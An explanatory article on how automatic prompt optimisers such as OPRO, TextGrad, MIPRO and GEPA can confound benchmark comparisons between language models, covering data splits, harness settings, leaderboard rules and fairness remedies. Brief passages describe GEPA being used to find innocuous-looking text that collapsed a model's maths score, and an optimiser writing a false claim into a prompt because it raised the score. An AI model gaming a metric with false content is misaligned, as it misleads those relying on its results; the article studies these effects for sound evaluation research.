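# Prompt Optimisation as a Confound in AI Benchmarks, and the Logging of Optimised Prompts for Audit

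## Benchmark scores, prompts and automatic prompt optimisers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. A large language model (a system such as GPT-4 or Claude, which takes in text and continues it) usually gets a single score, the percentage of items it answers correctly. That score depends on both the model and the prompt, which is all the text the model receives along with each question. Prompt optimisation is the search for wording that raises the score. People still do much of this by hand, but researchers have also written programs, called prompt optimisers, that propose prompts, score them on sample items and keep the best.

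An optimised prompt can help a model do a job well, but it complicates comparisons between models, because a difference in scores may reflect the work put into the prompts. A factor like this, which affects the score and differs between the models compared, is called a confound. If an evaluator keeps a dated log of every prompt tried and its scores, an outside auditor has some means of checking how a published figure was produced. What the log should contain depends on how a question becomes a score and what an optimiser does in that process.

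### From a question to a score

A multiple-choice benchmark item might be "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. Before the model receives the item, software puts other text around it. The system prompt comes first. It is a standing message about the model's role and manner, such as "You are a helpful assistant". An instruction for the task follows. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from "Answer the given multiple choice question" and added fixed format rules, such as requiring the answer to be inside certain tags. The evaluator may also insert worked examples (called few-shot examples or demonstrations), which are other questions with their correct answers and sometimes the reasoning. The item itself usually comes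 last.

The model replies with running text, so the software has to find the answer in it. For example, the model might write three sentences on the composition of air and finish with "Answer: B". *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) requires the last line to consist of "Answer:" and one of the four letters. A short program can search for that pattern, compare B with the answer key and record a 1. If the model had stopped at "so it must be nitrogen", the same program would have found no letter and recorded a 0 for a correct answer. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more forgiving rule for mathematics problems. It takes the last boxed expression in the reply, or looks for a phrase like "final answer" if there is no box, then tidies the notation and accepts numbers that agree to within 0.000001.

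The benchmark score is the average of the marks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions written by experts, each question is therefore worth about half a percentage point.

The harness is the software and settings that turn benchmark items into prompts, run the model and score its answers. The settings can affect scores, as can the wording of the prompt. One setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. OpenAI had reported 53.6% for GPT-4o on GPQA at a temperature of 0.5, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues, using OpenAI's own prompt at a temperature of 0, got 51.0%. The gap is about five questions and could be due to chance. When a model has to act as well as answer, the harness includes a scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and repeated steps. For instance, a coding scaffold compiles the model's program and returns the error messages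 to the model, for as many attempts as the evaluator allows.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a benchmark score by more than 20 percentage points. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried three short openings with Google's model PaLM 2-L on GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic problems. "Let's think step by step" scored 71.8%, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, and "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step", which roughly combines the other two, scored 49.4%. Such results are hard to predict, which is a large part of the case for letting a program search for prompts.

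Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as answer science questions or write working code, while safety benchmarks measure whether it behaves acceptably, for example by refusing to help with a crime.

### Which items the optimiser may use

How far the final score can be trusted depends on which items the optimiser used. The training set holds items whose text and answers the optimiser may read while it writes prompts. The selection set, which many papers call the validation set, holds the items on which it compares candidate prompts. A candidate is any prompt that the optimiser proposes and scores. The held-out set holds items that played no part in proposing or choosing the prompt. Melcer and colleagues, for example, took 30 training questions and 50 selection questions from the wider GPQA collection and kept the 198 Diamond questions for the final test.

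The documentation of DSPy, a software library for building and tuning programs made of language-model calls, suggests using 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation. People often do the reverse when training neural networks. The split makes sense here because an optimiser can propose a new prompt from a handful of examples but needs many more to test whether that prompt is better.

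Papers do not use these names consistently, and a "training set" quite often also serves as a selection set. An auditor needs to know whether the search used test items, either as input to the optimiser or to help choose between candidate prompts. Test items used in either way are no longer held out.

### The optimiser's task

Write $M$ for the model, $I$ for the instruction, $E$ for the worked examples and $S$ for the selection set, which consists of questions $x$ paired with their correct answers $y$. The marking rule $\mu$ gives each reply a mark between 0 and 1. The optimiser looks for the instruction and examples with the highest mean mark:

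$$(I^*, E^*) = \arg\max_{I,\,E}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mu\big(M(I,E,x),\,y\big)$$

*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in nearly this form, with the average taken over the training set. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the expected mark over the whole distribution of tasks, subject to a limit on the number of rollouts (runs of the system on one item, including the marking). People want a prompt with a high expected mark, but a program can only compute the average over $S$. Because the search keeps the highest of many such averages, the one it keeps tends to overestimate the prompt's expected mark.

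Optimisers can't calculate the best instruction directly, because an instruction can be any string of text and the companies that sell access to models rarely release the weights that a mathematical method would need. Optimisers therefore propose candidate instructions and test them.

In a hypothetical search, the selection set has ten chemistry questions. The optimiser starts from the seed prompt "Answer the question" and proposes four candidates.

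| Prompt | What it adds to the seed | Items answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% |
| Candidate 1 | a request to reason step by step | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |
| Candidate 2 | two worked examples | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 70% |
| Candidate 3 | step-by-step reasoning and a check of the units | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 80% |
| Candidate 4 | advice to rule out options first | 1, 2, 9, 10 | 40% |

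The search keeps candidate 3, which scored one item higher than candidate 2. Candidate 4 has the lowest score in the table, but it is the only prompt that solved items 9 and 10, and one of the optimisers described below would use that fact.

### Four optimisers

The best-known methods differ mainly in how much information the program receives about a prompt's failures and successes before it generates the next one.

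OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), developed by Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses one model, the scorer, to answer questions and another, the optimiser, to write instructions. At each step, the program builds a "meta-prompt" containing the twenty best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their accuracies, along with three training questions and a request for a new instruction that scores as high as possible. It sends this meta-prompt to the optimiser eight times to get eight new instructions. The scorer then answers the training questions under each new instruction, and the program adds the results to the list. By default, this repeats for 200 steps. OPRO changes only the instruction and adds no worked examples to the scorer's prompt. On GSM8K, it started from "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5% on the training sample, and by the sixth step had reached 78.2%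 with "Let's do the math!". At step 107 it produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2% on the test set, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step".

For GSM8K, Yang and colleagues drew the sample from the official training questions (3.5% of them, or about 260) and tested on 1,319 others. Their default runs had no separate selection set, so they used the same items to guide the search and to choose the winning instruction. They report that training accuracy was often 5% to 20% above test accuracy. According to its caption, their table of GSM8K results shows the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. If they tested several finished instructions and picked the best, the choice depended partly on test scores, and the 80.2% is not quite a held-out score.

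An OPRO table shows that a prompt scored 63, but not why. TextGrad, the method of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, provides reasons as written criticism. It is named after the gradients used to train neural networks, which are numbers showing how each weight should change to reduce the error. In TextGrad, a language model writes the equivalent in words. In each round, a cheaper model (GPT-3.5 in the prompt experiments) answers three training questions. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then reads the answers and their evaluation and explains what was wrong and how the system prompt should change. A final call rewrites the prompt to address the criticism. The program then runs the new prompt on the selection set and adopts it only if it does better than the previous one.

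The optimiser used at most 36 examples, in twelve rounds of three questions, yet scores rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. For the object-counting task, the researchers used separate sets of 50 training, 100 selection and 100 test items, which kept the test items out of the search.

TextGrad also has a second mode that works on the test questions themselves, improving the answer to each one separately instead of improving one prompt for all of them. GPT-4o answers a GPQA question, criticises its own answer and revises it three times, and a majority vote over the versions decides the final answer. The score rose from 51% to 55%. This process doesn't use the answer key, so it would be unfair to call it cheating. But it uses several times the computation per question, and the 55% doesn't measure the effect of a better prompt.

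OPRO and TextGrad leave worked examples unchanged in these experiments, while MIPROv2 tunes them together with the instruction. DSPy, which distributes MIPROv2, describes three stages: the program collects worked examples, proposes instructions and searches for the best combination. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues give the details in their paper on the original MIPRO. In the first stage, called "bootstrapping" because the model produces its own examples, the program runs training questions through the model and keeps the question, reasoning and answer for each one the model answered well enough. In the second stage, another model writes candidate instructions from a summary of the dataset, a summary of the program and some of the bootstrapped examples.

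In the third stage, MIPRO searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. Ten instructions and ten sets of examples make 100 combinations for one model call and 10,000 for a program with two calls. MIPRO uses Bayesian optimisation to avoid trying them all: it estimates from the results so far how good each choice is, and tries a promising combination next. Each trial scores one combination on a small random batch. At intervals, MIPRO scores the combinations with the best averages on the full set, and at the end it returns the one with the highest full score. With Meta's small model Llama-3-8B, MIPRO did best on five of seven tasks. Worked examples usually contributed more than instructions. The clearest exception was a task with rules about the form of the answer that a few examples could not convey.

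The original MIPRO computed its full scores on the 500 training items and left the test set aside. *What the Heck Even is the MIPROv2 Optimizer?* (c5huracan, 2025), a personal blog post and so a weak source, describes version 2 as drawing its small batches from the validation set. Whichever set the program uses, bootstrapping copies items into the prompt with their solutions. If somebody had given the optimiser test items as training data, the finished prompt might well contain some of them, and anyone with the text of the prompt could check for them.

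GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), by Agrawal and colleagues, reads the most. It starts by splitting its data into a feedback set, which serves for training, and a selection set, on which it scores the seed prompt. Then it repeats the following steps until the budget of rollouts runs out:

1. Choose one prompt from the pool as the parent.
2. Run the system with this prompt on a few feedback items, and save the full transcripts (reasoning, tool calls, outputs) along with any comments from the marking, such as a compiler's error messages.
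3. Give the transcripts, comments and current prompt to a reflection model, which works out what went wrong and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few items. If it does better than its parent, score it on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.

At the end GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set, just as in the invented search. It differs from the simpler methods in how it chooses the parent in step 1. A program that always builds on the current leader tends to get stuck with one idea. GEPA instead finds the prompts that did best on each selection item, then discards every prompt that another one equals or beats on all items and beats on at least one. If all four candidates in the table above had got through step 4, the seed and candidates 1 and 2 would be discarded, because candidate 3 solves everything they solve and more.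 Candidate 4 would stay because of items 9 and 10. GEPA draws the next parent with a probability proportional to the number of items on which each remaining prompt is among the best, which is eight for candidate 3 and four for candidate 4. The worst prompt in the table would therefore have a one-in-three chance of being the next parent. In a test on four tasks with the model Qwen3 8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always building on the leader.

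Over six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, while MIPROv2 reached 58.7%. Giummarra and colleagues ran GEPA on two newer open models and found clear gains on a mathematics benchmark but none on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. With one of the models, GEPA searched and then returned the seed prompt. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for harmless-looking trivia that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. The model ended most of its replies with the placeholder from the format rule instead of its answer, so the drop is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

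In the main experiments, the optimisers could read the training items in full, but they received only scores from the selection set and had no access to the test items. Some training content does end up in the prompts. The published example prompt for HotpotQA includes a sample search query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011, which looks as if it came from a training question. In a separate experiment on writing fast code for graphics chips, Agrawal and colleagues deliberately put the tasks to be solved into both the feedback set and the selection set so that GEPA could "overfit" them, in their word. With GPT-4o, the share of the 35 tasks on which the generated code beat the standard version rose from nearly zero to over 20%. This approach is reasonable for an engineer who needs those 35 programs, but the figure is a poor estimate of how the model would do on other tasks.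 GEPA was used in both the main experiments and this one, so readers can tell the two kinds of result apart only from a record of which items it was given.

### Criticism or many draws?

TextGrad and GEPA both assume that a model can read its failures and work out how to improve the prompt. In a December 2025 study, Melcer and colleagues tested this assumption for TextGrad-style methods. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three tasks: GPQA Diamond, multi-step arithmetic with made-up operators, and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth.

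Melcer and colleagues replaced the correct answers with false ones during training, which should make the prompt worse if written criticism works like a gradient. They found no significant drop in test accuracy on any task. They also trained for 100 rounds on the same 30 questions, long enough for a neural network to memorise them, but accuracy on those questions stayed about the same after the first ten rounds. When they asked a model to improve the prompt without any data, the new prompt beat the starting one on GPQA and on the arithmetic task. Their explanation is that the optimiser mostly adds general advice, on format or on reasoning before answering, and rarely learns anything from a particular question.

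The criticism helped in some cases. On Web of Lies, removing the correct answers from the evaluation entirely hurt performance, at least when each new prompt replaced the old one without a check, and the full chain of criticisms beat a single request for a new prompt. On the arithmetic task, optimisation with feedback also beat a request to improve the prompt without data. "No significant drop" is weaker evidence in some comparisons than in others. When using a selection set to choose among several new prompts, Melcer and colleagues were limited to five repetitions, and they estimated a 12% chance of detecting even a large effect in one such comparison.

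The evidence that drawing many prompts helps comes from a follow-up on Web of Lies, in which a second model, the critic, judged the answers, and the answer key was used only to improve the critic. Checking prompts on a selection set had helped a great deal in this setting. The check might have stopped bad prompts from replacing good ones, or it might have helped because the program now generated several prompts and so had several chances of a lucky find. Melcer and colleagues ran the search with one to five new prompts per round. The check brought no significant gain over no check with one new prompt ($p = 0.44$), but it did with five ($p = 0.0014$). Accuracy tended to rise with the number of prompts, though the correlation was weak ($\tau = 0.246$). This suggests that the gain came from the extra draws, but the follow-up covered only one task, one model and one kind of feedback, and the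 selection set had brought no significant gain on the other two tasks.

One of the lucky finds, a very successful Web of Lies prompt, contained a strongly worded section against ever accepting "unknown" as an answer. The section goes back to a round in which the critic mistakenly insisted that all three characters told the truth, when the status of one was impossible to determine. The optimiser then rewrote the prompt to say that these puzzles always have definite answers. This false claim raised the score because the model answered "unknown" too often, and that answer is rarely right. When the optimiser had access to the true answers, it wrote milder and more accurate advice, which worked less well.

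In an older experiment, by contrast, the history of earlier scores clearly mattered. Yang and colleagues compared OPRO with a version that generated 50 instructions at once, without that history. On GSM8K, the best of the 50 was still the seed, "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.8% on the test set. After five steps of eight instructions each, OPRO had one that scored 76.3%. Melcer and colleagues suggest that models have changed since, and that recent ones write an elaborate prompt at the first attempt, which leaves less for later rounds to add. This is plausible, but neither team ran old and new models on the same task, so for now it remains a guess.

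## When prompt choice confounds a comparison between models

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same benchmark, first with the harness's default prompt and then with a prompt optimised for each model.

| | Default prompt | Optimised prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Model B | 74% | 79% | 5 points |
| B's lead over A | 4 points | 1 point | |

B leads in both columns, but a reader who sees only A's optimised 78% next to B's default 74% will conclude that A is four points better. Both figures are correct, but they aren't comparable because only A's prompt was optimised. A's developer could produce this misleading comparison unintentionally by spending a month on prompts for A and then copying B's score from a public leaderboard.

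Prompt choice confounds a comparison between models when one model's prompt was optimised and the other's wasn't. This confound is easy to mistake for noise or for an interaction between prompt and model, which can also change the gap between two models' scores.

An interaction occurs when a prompt, or a change of prompt, suits one model better than another. In the example, both models had a prompt search, so neither had an unfair advantage, but A gained eight points and B gained five, which narrowed the gap. If A had gained ten, it would have overtaken B, and the comparison in each column would still have been fair.

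Noise is the variation in scores that comes from drawing different questions or rerunning the evaluation. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score near 75% has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the gap between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Chance could therefore easily explain B's one-point lead after optimisation. It could also easily explain the three-point difference in gains, which depends on four scores and has a standard error of about 2.7 points. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, these standard errors would be more than twice as large.

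A standard statistical model puts the three into one equation. The score of model $m$ with prompt $p$ is

$$s_{mp} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mp}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ the effect of the model, $\beta_p$ the effect of the prompt on models in general, $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ the extra effect of this prompt on this model, and $\varepsilon_{mp}$ noise. If A has prompt $p$ and B has prompt $q$, the gap between their scores is

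$$(\alpha_A-\alpha_B) + (\beta_p-\beta_q) + \big((\alpha\beta)_{Ap}-(\alpha\beta)_{Bq}\big) + (\varepsilon_{Ap}-\varepsilon_{Bq})$$

Giving both models the same prompt removes the second term, the general advantage of a better prompt, but not the third. Adding questions or repeating runs reduces only the last term.

How much the prompt, the model and resampling each contribute to variance differs a lot between tasks. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of answers to the prompt, 41% to the choice of model and 11% to resampling the same model. For fluency, the prompt accounts for only 4% and resampling for 34%, so an evaluator who takes one sample per prompt could easily mistake noise for a prompt effect. In *ReasonBENCH* (2025), repeating a run explains about 1% of the variance between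 individual results, far less than item difficulty and the interactions of systems with benchmarks and items. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which tested three families of prompts, the variance due to the prompt, including its interaction with the model, was small compared with other sources.

### The same search for every model

An experimenter can rule out the confound by giving every model the same treatment. Any change in the ranking must then come from noise or from an interaction between model and treatment.

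Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, did this with HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an established benchmarking framework with public leaderboards. They connected it to DSPy and ran six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical, with five kinds of prompt:

- HELM's baseline, which has no worked examples and does not ask for reasoning
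- the same instruction in DSPy's format
- that format with a request to reason step by step
- worked examples chosen by random search
- instructions and examples chosen by MIPROv2.

The two optimisers used training and selection items but no test items. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the baseline scored 60.5%, DSPy's format 61.4%, step-by-step reasoning 66.2% and the optimisers 66.3%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from asking for reasoning rather than from the search. The paper's headline gain of 6 points is calculated using the best method for each model. It ranges from 2.3 points for OpenAI's o3 Mini to 12.6 for the small open model Qwen3 4B. Luck probably contributes a little, because the "best" method is the one with the highest test score.

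The ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patient notes, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0% with the baseline prompt. With the best prompt for each, Claude led by 35.3% to 34.7%. A likely reason is that o3 Mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering regardless of the prompt, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet (in the mode tested) mostly did so only when asked. HELM's baseline prompt was the same for every model but handicapped only some of them.

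Not all the changes are as convincing. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, a 0.8-point lead for o3 Mini became a 2.2-point lead for Claude, but each score has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 to 3 points. On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-4o rose from 81.1% to 90.7% and passed Gemini 2.0 Flash, which stayed at 84%. That change is hard to attribute to chance. Averaged over all seven benchmarks, however, the six models rank in the same order before and after, though the gaps between them differ.

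Aali and colleagues ran each search only once, so nobody knows how much a second search would have changed the result. A drop on MMLU-Pro suggests that it could have mattered, since MIPROv2 lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5% with a selection set of only 35 questions.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found larger changes in rank. They tested five anonymised models from 2024 on three public datasets and five internal ones from the software company SAP. They used TextGrad, with GPT-4o as the critic, to tune an instruction for each model, and compared the rankings before and after using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs of models that stay in the same order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half the pairs swap and −1 for a complete reversal.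 The mean over the eight datasets was 0.23, so nearly four pairs in ten swapped. On the three public datasets, where they also tried MIPRO with worked examples, it was 0.36.

Several of these numbers are weak evidence. Five models make only ten pairs, so reversing one pair changes tau by 0.2. On OpenbookQA, a set of science questions, tau was −0.11, but the optimised scores all lay between 94.8% and 97.2% on 500 questions. The best and worst models were therefore only twelve questions apart, which is weak evidence of the five models' true order. On the dataset for database queries, Sadjoli and colleagues had only 56 items. They tested on all 56 and drew the training and selection items from the same set, so those scores are not held out. Their detailed table also repeats the GSM8K figures in the MMLU rows, so readers cannot check the MMLU results. They also ran each search only once.

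Some of the larger gains come from changes in the form of the answer. On GSM8K, the marking rule takes the last number in the reply. One model correctly worked out that Tom has 91 trees, but it finished with "91 trees left after 10 years", so the rule recorded 10. The optimised prompt told the model to put the final answer at the end. On a task of extracting data from delivery notes, another model rose from 24.6% to 73.1%, and the paper's example shows it returning empty values under the original prompt. Such gains matter to a company that needs output its software can read, but they may not belong in a comparison of mathematical ability.

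Both studies used models that are now old. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, several of them recent, on chess puzzles from Lichess. It used 559 puzzles for optimisation and 559 for testing, and counted a puzzle as solved only if the model found every move of the solution. Each model began with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move". Six optimisers were then run three times each to improve it. A ninth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote new instructions for the optimisers that needed a model to write them.

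| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser's mean | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | SIMBA |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 32.7% | SIMBA |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.5% | GEPA |

SIMBA, like GEPA, tunes both instructions and examples, and it learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones. Flash Lite started more than five points behind Luna and Muse Spark and finished ahead of both. Its lead over Luna is about three times its standard error over the repeated runs, but its lead over Muse Spark is little more than one standard error, so it is safer to treat those two as level. Choosing the best of six optimisers by test score also inflates the winner's score.

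Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one optimiser. Lesort and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran, but 14 of the 43 combinations in which an optimiser changed the prompt were significant at the 5% level, compared with about two expected by chance. Some searches lowered scores. Luna's fell from 31.7% to 23.2% with an optimiser that only adds worked examples. The optimisers ran with their standard settings, not with equal budgets, which matters more for ranking the optimisers than for ranking the models.

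### Whether a prompt helps other models

If a good prompt helped every model equally, there would be no interaction between prompt and model, and an evaluator could optimise once and use the result for all. To test this, Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt found for each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the others. Of the 49 pairs, 31 improved on the starting prompt, 16 got worse and two stayed the same. The prompt that had helped Flash Lite so much lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, helped all seven. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any optimiser had achieved on DeepSeek directly.

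That last result is some evidence against the idea that a prompt optimised for a model is the best prompt for it. Searches are limited, and a search on one model can find advice that a search on another misses. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) reports a more regular pattern in a study of grammar correction with four models. After a search of about a hundred candidates per model, each selected prompt's gains often carried over to the other models but tended to be largest on the model it was selected for.

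A tuned prompt usually combines general advice with adaptations to one model, and nobody can tell from its text how much of each it contains. An evaluator who optimises a prompt on model A and then uses it for every model still favours A, even though the wording is the same for all of them.

### When contributors choose their own prompts

The rules of a public leaderboard can allow model A with an optimised prompt to be compared with model B with a default prompt. MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark) ranks embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Many of these models also take a short instruction, such as a request to find passages that answer a question. MTEB runs one prompt per task, and a model's contributor may replace the default prompt with another.

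Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much prompt choice can change a model's ranking. They had three language models write task-specific prompts, checked them by hand, and ran about 40 per task on six open embedding models and eleven English tasks. In a hypothetical leaderboard where bge-large used its best prompt for each task and the other five models kept their defaults, bge-large rose from fifth to third. When one model used its best prompts and the other five used their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which normally ranks last.

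The second scenario requires someone who controls all the prompts, such as a company comparing its product with others in a report. The first requires only a contributor who tries 40 prompts and submits the best. Here too, the best prompt is best partly by luck, because Kostiuk and Enevoldsen picked it on the same data they used for the ranking.

They also found that most of the models had official scores above the median score across their prompts. They compare this with p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result, and add that a developer can do it in good faith by reporting the prompt that worked best during development. Another explanation is that developers may train a model with particular instructions, and it would then do better with those than with prompts a language model wrote later. Some official scores, especially for the BGE family, were also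 far below the scores with other prompts, so not all contributors had searched for their best prompt. The six models are small (at most 0.6 billion parameters), and larger ones may be less sensitive to prompt choice.

### Harness choices without any search

Rankings can change a good deal even without optimisation. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran twelve open models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 harness settings. The settings came from ordinary practice, not from an optimiser: six orders of the answer options, four ways of presenting them, and two settings with another scoring method. With the same questions and weights, gemma4-31b scored 31% under one setting and 89% under another.

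The scoring method mattered most. In the 24 ordinary settings, the model writes an answer and a program reads it. In the other two, the harness picks the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as a continuation of the question. Parupudi counted the share of questions that a model answered correctly under every variant of one choice, with the others held fixed. On average, it was 60% when only the order of options varied, 40% when only the format varied, and 31% when the scoring method varied. The last figure doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the two probability settings also reword the question as a text to complete. A reader who thinks probability scoring is wrong for chat models would drop both settings, and the effect of the harness would then look smaller.

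Even without those two settings, the models' ranking clearly depends on how the options are labelled. gemma4-31b came first when the options had letters, while qwen3-14b came first under all six option orders when the same question used digits. Both models received the same prompt each time, and letters and digits are both fair choices. Two other models came first under one setting each, but their leads of one and three questions are noise.

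In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break. On MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst characters was 18 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. For GPT-4o it was 46 points, from 78.6% with "@" to 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%, so the worst character was an exception. Any of the three small models could come first, depending on which character was used for all of them.

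These models are old, and Su and colleagues used a simple set-up without aiming for good scores. On ARC-Challenge, a science test, the spread for the same three models was only 2 to 10 points. Telling Qwen which character separates the examples raised its average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%. Part of the problem, then, is that the model has to infer where one example ends and the next begins.

Some researchers think that the marking causes much of this apparent sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid rules often mark correct answers as wrong, and reports that scores and rankings became much steadier across prompts when another language model judged the answers. Parupudi's grid is open to this objection, because he did not separate wrong answers from answers that the program failed to read. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that the judge has a prompt too, and that the effect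 of its wording on the verdicts also has to be measured. Marking cannot explain all of the sensitivity, because formatting can change how a model processes the prompt before it gives an answer. When Su and colleagues had a model look up a value in a list, they found that separating the examples with a line break instead of a space increased the model's attention to the relevant entry by 25%.

### One prompt for all, or one for each model?

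Evaluators disagree about what follows for a fair comparison. The case for a single fixed prompt runs like this:

1. A comparison between models should show the effect of changing the model.
2. To isolate that effect, the evaluator has to hold everything else constant.
3. The prompt is part of everything else.
4. So all models should get the same prompt.

Aali and colleagues quote another reason from HELM's designers, who wanted to steer development "towards generic language interfaces" that work without "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that performs well only with special wording is worse for most people, and a benchmark should count that against it.

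Sadjoli and colleagues argue for optimising the prompt separately for each model:

1. People consult evaluations to choose a model for a particular application.
2. Whoever builds the application will tune the prompt to the chosen model.
3. The best model after tuning may not be the best one before it.
4. So evaluators should tune the prompt for each model and compare the results.

Let $s(m,p)$ be the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$. The fixed approach picks the model with the highest $s(m,p_0)$ for some standard prompt $p_0$, while the other approach picks the one with the highest $\max_p s(m,p)$.

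The objection that no prompt is neutral challenges the second and third premises of the fixed approach. The same wording can suit one model better than another. Parupudi's evaluator has to choose letters or digits, and the choice determines which model wins. HELM's baseline looked like the plainest prompt possible, yet it lowered Claude's score on MedCalc-Bench by 14 points. A defender of the fixed approach can answer that the prompt only has to be public and typical of ordinary use. That seems right, but it weakens the conclusion, because the evaluator has then shown only that B beats A with this prompt, not that B would beat A with another reasonable one.

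Optimising the prompt separately for each model still leaves the comparison dependent on the evaluator's choices. A model's maximum score over all possible prompts would depend on the model alone, but it is useless for comparison because one of those prompts contains the answer key, with which almost any model would score close to 100%. Someone has to decide which prompts are allowed, and there is no neutral way to do that. Real searches also stop far short of the maximum, and where they stop depends on the seed prompt, the selection set, the budget, the optimiser and the model that writes the candidates.

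The model that writes the candidate prompts might produce instructions that suit models trained in a similar way. In the chess study, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the new instructions and its smaller relative, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, gained most, but the data don't support this explanation for the gain. Two of the optimisers only choose worked examples and never call the writer, and they raised Flash Lite to 32.4% and 33.2%, most of the way to its best score. GEPA, which relies on the writer, raised it only to 27.0%. Lesort and colleagues did not try a different writer, so the choice of writer could still have affected the other models' results. A similar bias is possible in the experiments of Sadjoli and colleagues, where GPT-4o was the only critic.

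The second premise of the argument for tuning also depends on the reader. It holds for a company like SAP, which may run one prompt a million times, but not for somebody who types questions into a chat window. A score reached after a long prompt search is a poor guide to the answers that person will get.

Neither approach ranks models independently of their prompts. In practice, the two approaches may disagree less than this argument suggests. Most of the gain Aali and colleagues measured came from asking models to reason step by step, and some of the largest gains Sadjoli and colleagues measured came from a clearer answer format. A fixed prompt that asks for reasoning and states the format precisely would remove both handicaps without any search. The remaining interactions between model and prompt, like those in the chess study, would be harder to remove.

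### Remedies

One way to keep the per-model approach fair is to give every model the same search budget. This prevents the crudest confound, where one model gets a month of prompt work and the other gets none. But it is not obvious how to measure the budget. In the chess study, Luna produced about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) of output per move and Flash Lite produced 14, so with an equal number of calls Luna would produce about a hundred times as much output. With equal spending, Flash Lite would get about eleven times as many calls. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) had a similar problem when comparing optimisers. It gave GEPA and a rival method the same number of calls on HotpotQA, but GEPA generated about 70 million characters of candidate text, compared with 46 million for the rival.

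Equal optimisation effort doesn't guarantee each model an equal benefit, either. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compared six optimisers on five models at one fixed budget. The paper's new method came first on all five, but second place went to different optimisers on different models, and each of these runners-up finished fourth or lower on some other model. An evaluator who used any one of these runners-up on every model would have favoured some models over others. Running two or three different optimisers on every model would reduce this risk, but would take two or three times the optimisation budget.

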